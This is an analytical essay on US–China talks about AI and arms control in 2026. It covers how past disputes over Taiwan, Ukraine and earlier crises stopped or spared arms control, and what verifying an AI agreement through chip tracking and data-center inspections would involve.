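The dialogue is formally part of the trade negotiations. In its official account of the eighth round of trade talks, held from September 20 to 23, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said that He and Bessent had set up the AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as the leaders of that mechanism, and had already held the first session. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* gives the same wording in English. In the ministry's list of ten results, AI comes seventh, between financial services and the extension of the trade truce.

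In the 2024 talks, the Foreign Ministry led for Beijing, and the State Department and the National Security Council led for Washington. Two months later, the Foreign Ministry also announced the suspension of the arms control consultations. Moving AI to He and Bessent gave it to more senior officials who handle trade, the subject both presidents follow most closely.

Moving the AI dialogue into the trade talks probably protects it from some disputes and exposes it to others. Beijing has held eight rounds of trade talks with Washington since 2025 and badly wants them to continue. To punish the United States over Taiwan by stopping the AI talks, it would have to cut them out of a negotiation it values, which is harder than declining a separate meeting between diplomats. But if a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths stopped He and Bessent from meeting, the AI dialogue would stop too, because it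 would have no officials of its own to keep it going.

Discussing AI and trade in the same talks also makes bargaining easier, because He Lifeng can ask for relief from chip controls when Bessent asks for warnings about AI incidents. Nixon's White House similarly brought missiles, Berlin and Vietnam together in Kissinger's private talks with Dobrynin, which let Kissinger link them whenever he wished. Greer's remark suggests that He and Bessent did not link the issues in September, but the arrangement allows them to.

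Bessent leads on relations with China, and his department also helped write the newest restrictions on China's access to chips. An official in that position can keep the two subjects separate or just as easily trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

He and Bessent had until the end of November to hold the second session. On November 10, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described the incident channel as something they had agreed to establish, which does not suggest that it was already in use. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, with Bessent present. Neither Bessent's account nor the reported Chinese one described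 this as the dialogue's second session.

### The chip rule of November 16

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on AI chips. The rule mainly increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries from which chips might reach China, and restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from data centers abroad that contain chips they can't buy. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

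Remote access had been an obvious gap in the controls, because a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could still use one in another country to train a model. The rule did not change which chips China could buy directly. The most advanced chip available under license was still the H200, Nvidia's second-best, and Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own chips.

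The timing probably had more to do with politics in Washington than with the AI dialogue. Nvidia's chief executive had just stepped down after confirming a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, an accusation China's Foreign Ministry called groundless. Officials were also investigating whether chips had been smuggled. The affair put pressure on the administration to look strict, and Bessent had publicly criticized the Commerce Department for not blacklisting a company with ties to the woman.

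China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. Its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end later in November, so Beijing could retaliate forcefully by letting the ban return.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met as planned on November 19. Xi greeted Trump at the airport the evening before. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) says Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two later joined Putin for the three-way meeting that produced the nuclear declaration.

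China called the talks "positive and constructive" in its readout, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It said the two sides would draw up an action plan for their relationship and cooperate more on AI and drug control. Xi said that disagreements which could not be resolved at once "should be managed constructively to prevent conflicts from escalating", a mild reference to the chip rule. The United States had not yet published its own account.

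Bessent reported a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that humans should always take part in such decisions. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) also quotes him describing a "robust discussion" of trade and AI.

If both governments mean it, the Shenzhen understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is weaker. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, pointed out that Biden and Xi had each put the Lima commitment in writing, whereas no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the understanding. Beijing may share Bessent's understanding of what Xi said, or may regard the exchange as a general remark.

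The wording is also vague, because Bessent did not say what makes a military action "major" or how much a human has to do. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds, for example, is involved but has little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendation.

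Bessent presented the understanding as separate from the competition over chips. Of the promise that no major operation should start without a human, he said, "There's nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that the chip restrictions were now in place. He was compartmentalizing, defending an agreement with China and a new restriction on China within a few sentences.

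### What the meeting is evidence of

A serious new chip restriction did not make Beijing cancel the leaders' summit, at least in the three days after it came out. Beijing also continued its trade talks, which belong to the same set of negotiations as the AI dialogue. On the day of the summit, China's Commerce Ministry said that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting on November 13 and that the working group on agriculture would meet soon.

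But Xi had strong reasons to receive Trump anyway. China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit, and Trump's absence would have spoiled an event that Beijing had spent a year preparing. Chinese officials also seem to have regarded Trump as their best protection against people in Washington who wanted more export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls".

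A meeting of leaders is a poor test of whether lower-level talks will survive, because Beijing has often halted such talks while its leaders kept meeting, as in 2010 and 2024. The better test is whether He and Bessent keep holding sessions on AI while the chip rule stands, and whether anyone answers the incident channel during a dispute.

Beijing's threat of countermeasures also still stood after the summit, because it was conditional on the two sides failing to find a solution. Three days of restraint therefore reveal little about whether Beijing would act on it.

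### What there is to withhold

The United States and China have not yet agreed to any limit on AI or any means of verification. Their agreements do not cap the size or ability of models, the number of chips or any military use of AI. They also do not let either side inspect the other's laboratories or data centers, or require either to supply data. The nuclear statement of 2024 and the reported understanding of 2026 are promises about how each military will make decisions, and neither side has offered the other a way to check them.

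A dispute can therefore stop only the talks and, once it is working, the incident channel. Either government could do that quietly, by not setting a date or not answering a call. Stopping the talks would still do harm, because they are the only place where officials can agree on what counts as an incident, and the channel is of little use until they do.

Interest in going further was limited. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulation of AI, according to Mint. But in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanges on incident reporting and methods for testing models, but wrote in May that China would not accept compliance frameworks that the United States alone defined.

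### The truce and Taiwan

The next fixed deadline is January 10, 2027, when the trade truce expires. The truce had been due to end on November 10, and in September the two sides extended it by only two months. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said both sides would look for a longer-term solution through high-level contacts before the end of the year. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

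If the truce lapsed, tariffs and other suspended measures could return, possibly including China's controls on rare earths, and He and Bessent would have to deal with that first. They might still talk about AI, since they negotiated repeatedly during the trade war. But AI would compete for time with subjects that companies and farmers press both governments about far more. The truce also ends a week after a new Congress takes office. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were signaling a push for stricter controls on advanced chips.

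Taiwan has so far affected the AI talks only indirectly. The AI agreement came out of Xi's September visit, which Beijing had threatened to cancel if Trump approved new arms for the island. If Trump approves the arms package he has been holding back, Beijing will have to decide whether to continue the AI dialogue. It has kept the trade talks going through worse disputes, but in 2024 it stopped the arms control consultations over arms sales worth about a tenth as much as this package.

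## What decides whether a dispute stops arms control

The table covers seventeen of the many disputes since 1967 between the United States and Moscow or Beijing that could have stopped arms control. It omits the Soviet walkout of 1983 and Gorbachev's package at Reykjavik, because in both cases Moscow linked one kind of weapon to another. Each duration runs from the stoppage to the next meeting, or to when the government that had stopped was ready to resume.

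| Dispute | Who linked | Layer withheld | Duration | Concession won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam and the Middle East, 1967 | Soviet Union | Talks | About a year | None |
| Invasion of Czechoslovakia, 1968 | United States | Talks and a summit | About 3 months | None |
| Vietnam and the Middle East, 1969 | United States | Talks | Under 5 months | None on Vietnam |
| Mining of Haiphong, 1972 | No one | Nothing | – | – |
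| Arab-Israeli war, 1973 | No one | Nothing | – | – |
| War in Ethiopia, 1978 | No one | Nothing | – | – |
| Invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | United States | Ratification | Permanent | None |
| Martial law in Poland, 1981 | United States | Talks | 6 months | None |
| Korean airliner, 1983 | No one | Nothing | – | – |
| Arrest of Nicholas Daniloff, 1986 | United States | A summit | Under 2 weeks | His release, in an exchange |
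| Bombing of China's Belgrade embassy, 1999 | China | Talks | 14 months | Apology and $32.5 million |
| Arms for Taiwan, 2010 | China | Talks | 8 to 10 months | None |
| Annexation of Crimea, 2014 | No one, for New START | Nothing | – | – |
| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | United States | Talks | 15 months | None |
| Western support for Ukraine, 2022 | Russia | Verification | 42 months, until the treaty expired | None |
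| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | China | Talks | 17 to 25 months | None |
| Arms for Taiwan, 2024 | China | Talks | No second round after 28 months | None |

Governments withheld cooperation in twelve of these disputes. They stopped talks or postponed a summit ten times, the United States left a treaty unratified once, and Russia ended verification once. No government exceeded an arms limit over an outside dispute. The government that withheld cooperation got something it had asked for in only two of the twelve cases.

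The count is crude because it gives a summit delayed by two weeks the same weight as a treaty that never took effect. It also relies on the reasons governments gave, although Reagan's officials were not ready for START in December 1981 and Beijing had never much wanted nuclear talks.

### Was the Cold War compartmentalized?

Jake Sullivan cited the Cold War as a precedent when he offered Russia talks in 2023, and many specialists describe the period as he did. Deep Cuts, a group of American, German and Russian arms control experts, calls Putin's suspension of New START a departure from the two countries' general practice of continuing to pursue and implement agreements when relations were bad.

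The record contradicts the part about pursuing agreements. Johnson, Nixon, Carter and Reagan each withheld talks, a summit or ratification at least once, and governments stopped some part of arms control in six of the ten Cold War disputes in the table. The evidence for the part about implementing agreements is much stronger. Neither superpower stopped carrying out an arms agreement because of an outside dispute, even during the nuclear alert of 1973.

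But implementation of the SALT agreements was easy to protect because they relied on satellites for verification and left neither government any inspections to refuse. Inspectors first entered missile bases in 1988, when Soviet troops were leaving Afghanistan and relations were improving. The Cold War therefore provides no example of a government admitting a hostile power's inspectors during a bitter war. New START inspections between 2014 and 2020 come closer, but Russia was not then fighting on the scale of 2022.

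Western governments are also partly responsible for the change. War on the Rocks' *U.S.-Russian Relations Can Still Get Worse* argues that the West was the first to stop keeping cooperation with Russia separate from disputes. That is fair for the G8 and military cooperation in 2014, and for the strategic stability dialogue, which Washington stopped in 2022, but not for New START.

### The case for linkage

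Leverage is the reason governments give most often. Nixon thought Moscow wanted arms talks enough to put pressure on Hanoi, and Beijing said in 2024 that arms sales to Taiwan had made nuclear consultations impossible. According to a column on the American news site HeraldNet, nuclear weapons are a matter of prestige for Moscow and Beijing and a tool for getting the United States to accept their demands, but Washington will probably do without negotiations that require a fundamental change in American foreign policy. No suspension in the table changed the course of a war or stopped an arms sale, which mostly supports this view.

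The table is biased against leverage, though, because a threat that works leaves no stoppage to record. In September 2026 Beijing threatened to cancel Xi's visit to Washington over arms for Taiwan. Trump held the package back, and the visit went ahead. The table also omits Berlin in 1971, where Moscow delivered an agreement before any stoppage. But it leaves out failed threats that governments quietly dropped as well, so it is hard to say how large the bias is.

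Advocates of linkage also argue that arms control needs consent at home. Kissinger told senators in 1979 that no administration could abolish the connection between a treaty and a rival's conduct. In *No Losers*, Perkovich argues more generally that negotiated restraint becomes impossible once leaders expect a compromise to hurt them more at home than it benefits them. He doubts that most elected American officials would now support any agreement that the leaders of Russia or China would accept.

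According to Perkovich, American military and congressional leaders usually want money for other weapons in return for supporting a treaty. He quotes Stuart Symington, a hawkish Democratic senator and former Air Force secretary, who complained in 1972 that the administration was using SALT to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". If a rival's invasion leads these leaders to demand more money, a president may decide to wait.

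The best reply is in Harold Brown's advice to Carter in January 1980 that SALT II was still worth having after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Domestic anger can explain why a government shelves a treaty without giving the government a reason to shelve anything else.

The most principled argument for linkage is that a state should not let a rival enjoy stable nuclear relations while it attacks others. Nixon feared that Moscow would use arms talks as a "safety valve" in this way. The PIR Center writers took the same view of the United States. They called Russia's agenda "a set lunch, not a choice of dishes from the menu", and said Washington must agree to discuss everything together. They also thought Russia could wait, because the United States lacked the forces for a sharp buildup in the next few years.

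*Beyond New START* (Albertson and Sokov, 2023) points out a difficulty with this argument. Nuclear agreements since the 1970s had neither prevented the invasion of Afghanistan nor helped Moscow stop American escalation in Vietnam. If arms control gave neither side much freedom to act elsewhere, ending it should restrain neither. A government that withholds the stability arms control provides also loses that stability itself. Moscow and Washington could therefore both sincerely accept this argument, each regarding the other as the aggressor, and end up with fewer safeguards without affecting the war.

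David Trachtenberg goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because Russia and China want to overturn the status quo and have no interest in stability as Americans define it. If he is right, there is no meaningful arms control to link to wider disputes. But Russia and China both gave notice of missile launches after suspending other nuclear cooperation, so they evidently want some stability, at least where a mistake could lead to a nuclear attack on them.

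### The case for keeping arms control separate

Lloyd Austin and George Shultz both argued that governments most need to talk when relations are worst. War on the Rocks similarly says that the measures that managed nuclear risk in the Cold War are breaking down "right when they're needed most". Podvig doubts that arms control dialogue can survive outright hostility, and Perkovich recalls an old jibe that arms control is possible only when political relations are good enough to make it unnecessary.

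The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of arms control. A launch notice takes minutes and protects the sender, while a treaty takes years and each government must defend it at home. The argument from danger is therefore strong for notices and crisis lines, but it gives less reason to expect progress on a treaty during a war. Perkovich adds that while political relations affect arms control, restraint in arms can also help improve those relations. SALT I is a good example, though it is hard to tell how much of the improvement it caused.

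Another argument is that inspections are hard to rebuild. Albertson and Sokov write that successful agreements come from slow, frustrating work by delegations, which succeeds only when both governments happen to be interested. Washington and Moscow negotiated New START quickly because they could draw on earlier treaties and on experts who had faced each other for years. Carrying it out also took constant work, since small disagreements could grow into large ones. Albertson and Sokov consider information the most valuable thing arms control provides, especially figures that both sides track over many years. When inspections stop, the experts move to other jobs and the record of figures is interrupted.

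The INF Treaty is evidence against putting too much weight on experience with inspections. Neither government had opened its missile bases to the other's inspectors before, but the treaty entered into force about sixteen months after Gorbachev offered to negotiate it separately. Rebuilding New START's system would be easier in one respect, because the procedures are already written. But if neither government wants to restart it, the experience gained from it will lose its value.

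Heather Williams judged in February 2023 that Russia had got nothing in return for suspending New START, and Shultz had argued long before that linkage rewarded bad behavior. Defenders of linkage can point to the two successes in the table, over Daniloff and the Belgrade embassy. In both cases the demands were specific, and the other government could meet them quickly without abandoning an ally.

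A government that suspends arms control may also want something other than a concession. Carter, for example, hoped to make Soviet leaders more cautious in future, and a table of concessions would not show whether he succeeded.

### Adding issues to make a deal

Economists and political scientists have studied linkage mostly as a way of reaching agreements. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known cases looked like attempts to use power over one issue to gain advantage on others. They added a different reason for linkage, from the economic theory of exchange. Two countries may be unable to agree on either of two issues separately, but if each cares more about a different issue, each can give way on the one it cares about less, and both gain. The Berlin bargain of 1971 worked roughly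 like this, because Moscow cared more about West Germany's treaty and the West cared more about access to the city.

James Sebenius, in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators can change. Adding an issue can create or widen a zone of possible agreement, the set of terms both sides prefer to no deal. It can also give one side a gain at the other's expense, or eliminate the zone. Removing an issue can have any of these effects too. For example, the INF Treaty became possible once Gorbachev stopped linking it to SDI. Sebenius also warned that a longer agenda is more complex and requires more information, which can upset the calculation.

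Linking two issues can also help cooperation on one while hurting it on the other. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* uses game theory to examine countries that are tempted to leave it to others to provide something that benefits everyone. Linking this problem to a second economic issue may persuade more countries to contribute, but may also reduce the number that cooperate on the second issue. Russia accepted a similar trade-off in 2022, when it put a working inspection system at risk in a dispute over the war in Ukraine.

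### Punishing across issues

Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, studied threats instead of trades. She started from the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a model in which each player gains by cheating once but both do better if both keep cooperating. Players cooperate because they would lose the other's future cooperation if they cheated. If a player who cheats on one issue also loses cooperation on another, players have more to lose by cheating, and cooperation on both issues may become more stable.

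Linking two issues works when governments have more than enough reason to keep their agreement on one of them. Suppose two governments benefit so much from limiting missiles that neither is close to cheating, while on a second issue each is only slightly tempted to cheat. The threat of losing the missile agreement may be enough to keep both cooperating on the second issue. Lohmann describes this as a credibility surplus on one issue spilling over to another that has a deficit. She applies the idea to links between domestic and international bargains, and also works out when governments do better to keep the two apart.

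By the same reasoning, linkage is dangerous when the temptation to cheat on the second issue outweighs the threat. The government cheats anyway, and its rival must either end the missile agreement or admit that it was bluffing. Ukraine was probably such a case. Russia and the United States both wanted limits on warheads, but Moscow wanted to win the war far more than it wanted inspections, and Washington was not going to drop Ukraine to get inspections back.

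There is little statistical evidence on linkage. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, wrote that apart from some suggestive case studies and a few indirect tests, nobody had shown systematically that linkage makes states more likely to reach an agreement or keep it, and he set out to test both claims. Poast's *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013) used alliances with buffer states, which lie between two warring rivals, as a hard test, because such states have trouble holding their allies to their promises. Both studies concern issues that states settle together in one bargain, so they provide little evidence on whether shutting out inspectors wins a concession elsewhere.

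### Why inspections are so exposed

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control, which states rarely agree to even though it would save nearly all of them money. A state must reveal enough to prove that it is not cheating, but what it reveals may help its rival attack it or outbuild it.

In their model, one state can arm secretly and the other can offer it better terms for not doing so. The agreement holds without inspections if the following condition is met (with slightly simplified notation):

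$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\geq\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

Here $S$ is the value that the deal creates by saving both states the cost of an arms race. In a given period, a secret program succeeds with probability $\lambda$, and the other state detects one that has not yet succeeded with probability $\tau$. The program costs $k$. If it works, it leaves the cheater better off by $G$ than if its rival had caught and punished it, and $\delta$ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from discovery, which also happens when a program succeeds, because success reveals it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. A state with good satellites has a high $\tau$, so it can accept limits without visiting its rival's bases.

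Where satellites are not enough, inspectors can raise $\tau$, but inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up than keep the agreement. If one side needs more transparency than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

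Coe and Vaynman's Cold War cases fit this well. An American proposal in 1964 to freeze strategic forces failed, and SALT I succeeded a few years later, after satellites had improved. In the first round of INF talks, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then later decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty let each side monitor only one of the other's missile factories, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The fit looks a little better in hindsight than it is, because they mostly infer the severity of the trade-off from what officials wrote while arguing about it.

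The model explains how states reach agreements rather than how those agreements are interrupted, but it suggests that a war can stop inspections even if no government intends to link the two. War makes information about a country's forces more valuable to its enemy's backer. Moscow raised this objection to readmitting American inspectors after the drone strikes on its bomber bases. If security was the real obstacle, de-escalation would do more to bring inspectors back than arguments for transparency.

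### When a threat works: an illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing inspections would leave the target state 3 units worse off, and that making the concession its rival demands would leave it 10 units worse off. The target refuses. It would concede only if losing inspections left it more than 10 units worse off.

The rival may suspend inspections even if it wins no concession. If it loses 2 by giving up its own visits but gains 1 from wartime secrecy and 3 from approval at home, it ends up 2 ahead. This gives the target another reason to refuse a concession, because it can see that readmitting inspectors would leave the rival worse off. Russia was probably in a similar position in 2023.

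The rival could succeed by asking for less. The target would accept a demand that meant a loss of only 2, which is roughly why Reagan obtained Daniloff's release. The rival could also add an offer worth 8. The target would then receive inspections and the offer, worth 11 together, in return for a concession that meant a loss of 10. Tollison and Willett described this trade, which makes sense for the rival if the concession is worth more to it than what it gives up.

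Real governments do not know these numbers. Albertson and Sokov think misperceptions about which side wanted or needed New START more shaped how valuable each side considered it as a hostage. They report that Russian inspectors chose not to examine the launchers the United States had converted, to build leverage. Moscow later complained publicly that it could not confirm those conversions.

Conceding may also be worse than it first appears, because a government that gives in once can expect another demand. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* cites the economist Thomas Schelling's trade-off between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's wish for the best possible terms. Two governments that both prefer an agreement to none can still hold out for better terms for years.

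### What instability costs: an illustration

Linkage also affects whether states think an agreement is worth making. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agreement costs 30 units to set up and yields 4 a year. If it has a 5 percent chance of ending each year, it lasts 20 years on average and yields 80, which more than covers the cost. At a 20 percent chance, it lasts 5 years on average and yields 20, so the governments would do better not to make it. They break even at about 13 percent, when it lasts seven and a half years on average.

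A pause does much less damage than a permanent end. If disputes interrupt the agreement one year in five but it always resumes, it yields 3.2 a year on average. With the same 5 percent chance of ending, it still yields 64 in total. States that expect disputes therefore have good reason to make an agreement easy to restart. The calculation leaves out the risk that a government uses the pause to cheat, which is the main objection to suspension clauses in arms treaties.

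Setting up an agreement takes years of negotiation, and a president may have to promise weapons to win votes for it. The chance that an agreement will end depends on how governments have behaved before. Perkovich notes that the United States left both the ABM Treaty and the nuclear agreement with Iran while the other side was complying, and that many countries now question whether the United States can be trusted. Russia has violated some treaties and suspended others. Each government therefore has reason to expect an agreement to be short-lived, and that expectation can keep negotiations from starting.

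### Five conditions

Arming the other side's enemy is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop arms control. The Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam when it signed SALT I, and the United States was arming the Afghan resistance when it signed the INF Treaty. In 1980, the United States stopped ratification of SALT II over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, a country it had not been defending. Arms for Ukraine and Taiwan did play a part in later stoppages. Arms deliveries probably matter more when the recipient can use the weapons against the sites that inspectors visit, or when the other side claims the recipient's territory as its own.

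The relative value of the agreement to each side explains more about whether a dispute stops arms control. Soviet leaders kept the 1972 summit because they wanted what it offered, while Beijing gave up nuclear consultations it had never much wanted. But historians often infer how much a government wanted an agreement from whether it kept it, which makes the explanation circular. Documents from before the decision are better evidence. The Politburo minutes of February 1987, for example, record that Gromyko wanted a partial agreement before Gorbachev offered one.

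A dispute can also change the value of an agreement. Podvig thinks Moscow valued agreements mainly as recognition of its standing. He argues that numerical parity rarely decided its choices, since Russia accepted unequal numbers in arms treaties of 1993 and 2002. In his view, a focus on narrow technical questions also signaled that both sides accepted the wider status quo. New START could therefore become less valuable to Moscow as relations worsened, even though the warhead numbers had not changed.

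The clearest pattern is that the outcome varied with the layer of arms control at stake. Governments often stopped talks over an outside dispute, but they stopped verification only once and never broke limits. This fits how much a government gives up by taking each step. Podvig's less flattering explanation is that limits survived because treaties often codified modernization plans both sides had already made, and because neither side could quickly expand its forces beyond them.

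Domestic opposition mattered most when a legislature had to vote. It helped stop SALT II in 1980, but it could not stop Reagan's negotiators in 1983 or the extension of New START in 2021. Coe and Vaynman consider domestic politics secondary, arguing that hawks block treaties mainly because the other side refuses monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy them. SALT II casts some doubt on this, because Nunn and other undecided senators were bargaining over the defense budget at least as much as over verification.

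Political upheaval can also help arms control. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that domestic volatility makes them more likely. When a rival's politics are changing, a government that was sure the rival would cheat becomes less sure, and it may risk an agreement if it can monitor the other side closely. In the months before the INF breakthrough, Gorbachev's advisers were assessing Reagan's difficulties over the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 midterm elections. Vaynman's argument explains why states sign agreements, but a change of government could produce one treaty and still disrupt the ratification of another, and the American election of 1980 did not help SALT II.

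Satellites and other independent means of checking help arms limits survive a dispute, but they also make inspections easier to suspend. Satellites let both superpowers keep to the SALT II limits without ratification, and they helped the United States conclude in 2025 that Russia had not exceeded New START's limits on a large scale. Because they make losing inspections less serious, a government gains less leverage by withholding inspections and can do so with less risk of losing the limits too. If only inspectors could check a limit, suspending inspections would give a government more leverage, but the limit would also be much more likely to collapse.

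### What the cases cannot separate

Five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so the seventeen disputes in the table can't cover every combination. Many of the disputes also resemble one another. All the Taiwan cases involve a government with few nuclear weapons, a strong preference for secrecy and no agreed limits on its arms. Beijing's suspensions would look the same whether Taiwan was the whole reason for them or partly an excuse.

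Russia's refusal of inspections has too many possible causes to tell which was decisive. By August 2022 the United States was supplying large quantities of weapons to Ukraine, the pandemic had already kept inspectors out for more than two years, and Putin had no legislature to persuade. Comparing this with 2014 helps narrow the causes, because inspections continued then under the same treaty and the same Russian president. But in 2014 Obama had refused to send Ukraine lethal weapons, the fighting was much smaller, and inspectors were already visiting bases. Any of these differences could explain why inspections continued.

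Earlier cases also influenced later ones. Shultz defended continuing the talks in 1983 partly by criticizing what Carter had done, and the PIR Center writers rejected compartmentalization partly because of how the Cold War had ended. A method that worked in 1972 may fail later because the other side has learned from it. Perkovich thinks rivalries among three or more nuclear powers are harder to manage than the old rivalry between two, since an American buildup against China will prompt Russia to respond.

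The two factors hardest to separate are the layer at stake and independent checking. Whenever Moscow and Washington kept limits through an outside dispute, those limits covered missiles, submarines and bombers that satellites could count reasonably well. The limits might have survived because breaking them would start an arms race, or because each side could see that the other was keeping them. The INF Treaty could have helped distinguish these explanations, since it covered small mobile missiles that satellites could miss, but relations were already improving when its inspections began.

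## Which pattern a US–China agreement on AI would follow

The United States and China have not yet agreed to any limits on AI, so most of the evidence on how such limits would fare in a dispute comes from nuclear weapons, which differ from AI in ways that affect linkage.

An agreement limiting AI would probably count chips, and the United States already restricts how many of the best ones China can get. American trade rules therefore affect how many chips China would have to declare, whereas they could not change how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had to declare, because nobody was selling it any. Before the rule of November 16, the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centers abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to NDTV Profit's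 *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. An honest Chinese declaration would reveal the smuggled chips, and the United States could use it to stop the smuggling.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents its methods as a way to enforce export controls and adds that they could later monitor an international agreement. That overlap is a drawback for Beijing, because chip inspections would help the United States in its effort to cut off China's supply. Coe and Vaynman argued that arms agreements fail when inspections reveal too much beyond whether a country is complying.

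Chips are also part of the trade truce. NDTV Profit describes a tacit understanding under which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council said that export controls upset Beijing "practically more than anything else right now other than maybe Taiwan".

Taiwan is the issue over which Beijing most often suspends talks, and it also makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, which an agreement would limit. Vietnam and Afghanistan complicated nuclear talks, but neither country made the missiles under negotiation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that any check on where chips are depends on securing the supply chain, for example by monitoring the plants that make them. Taipei would have to admit the monitors, and Beijing objects to arrangements that treat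 Taipei as a government.

Unlike missiles, the leading AI systems belong to private companies. A government that promised inspections would need the power to make companies admit foreign inspectors, who might learn trade secrets. Companies also lobby over the wider disputes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed strict chip controls, while the American AI developer Anthropic wants tighter ones. The models are becoming subject to controls as well. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American officials using export controls to decide which American models the public can use. Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

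Finally, satellites can photograph a data center but cannot show what its computers are doing. After Russia shut out inspectors in 2022, American officials could still rule out a large breach of New START, partly because adding warheads takes time. A data center's operator can switch from running an existing model to training a new one without changing the hardware. Inspection results would also go out of date much faster, since a banned training run could begin the day after the inspectors left. Losing AI inspections would therefore hurt the other side more than losing New START's did, so a government that suspended them would gain more leverage but would also be more likely to destroy the limits.

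### Which checks need the rival's consent

Some checks need no cooperation from the rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using satellite and infrared images to find hidden data centers, and whistleblowers to report what happens inside them. An exporter can also trace its own chips through sales documents, at least until they reach a buyer who resells them.

Remote checks need consent at setup and then work as long as nobody interferes. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending the chip a signal and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates this method as novel but not invasive. Video cameras in a data center are intrusive mainly during installation. The host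 can defeat either method by disconnecting the equipment, but the other side would notice at once.

Every visit needs consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would add continuous on-site verification at declared data centers. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not determine.

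Under the draft treaty, a government that refused inspectors would have to shut down its data centers or break the agreement. That would remove the middle stage seen under New START, when Russia refused inspections but still promised to keep the treaty's limits. A government would think harder before refusing, but if it refused anyway, little of the agreement would be left.

Even willing hosts can show inspectors only what they have declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on how chips are used work only on monitored chips, and that a cheater would probably use small secret data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews methods for enforcing a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. It covers only technical feasibility, not sovereignty, which is the reason a host would give for turning inspectors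 away after an arms sale.

### Trading chips for safety

Singer, the Carnegie analyst, wants Washington to reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He thinks Chinese researchers now take extreme risks seriously for their own reasons. Shanghai AI Lab's tests for such risks, for example, gave results that an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his own company's. If he is right, Washington need not make concessions to get Beijing to discuss these risks. The change is only partial, though. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a count by the research group Concordia AI in which only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year.

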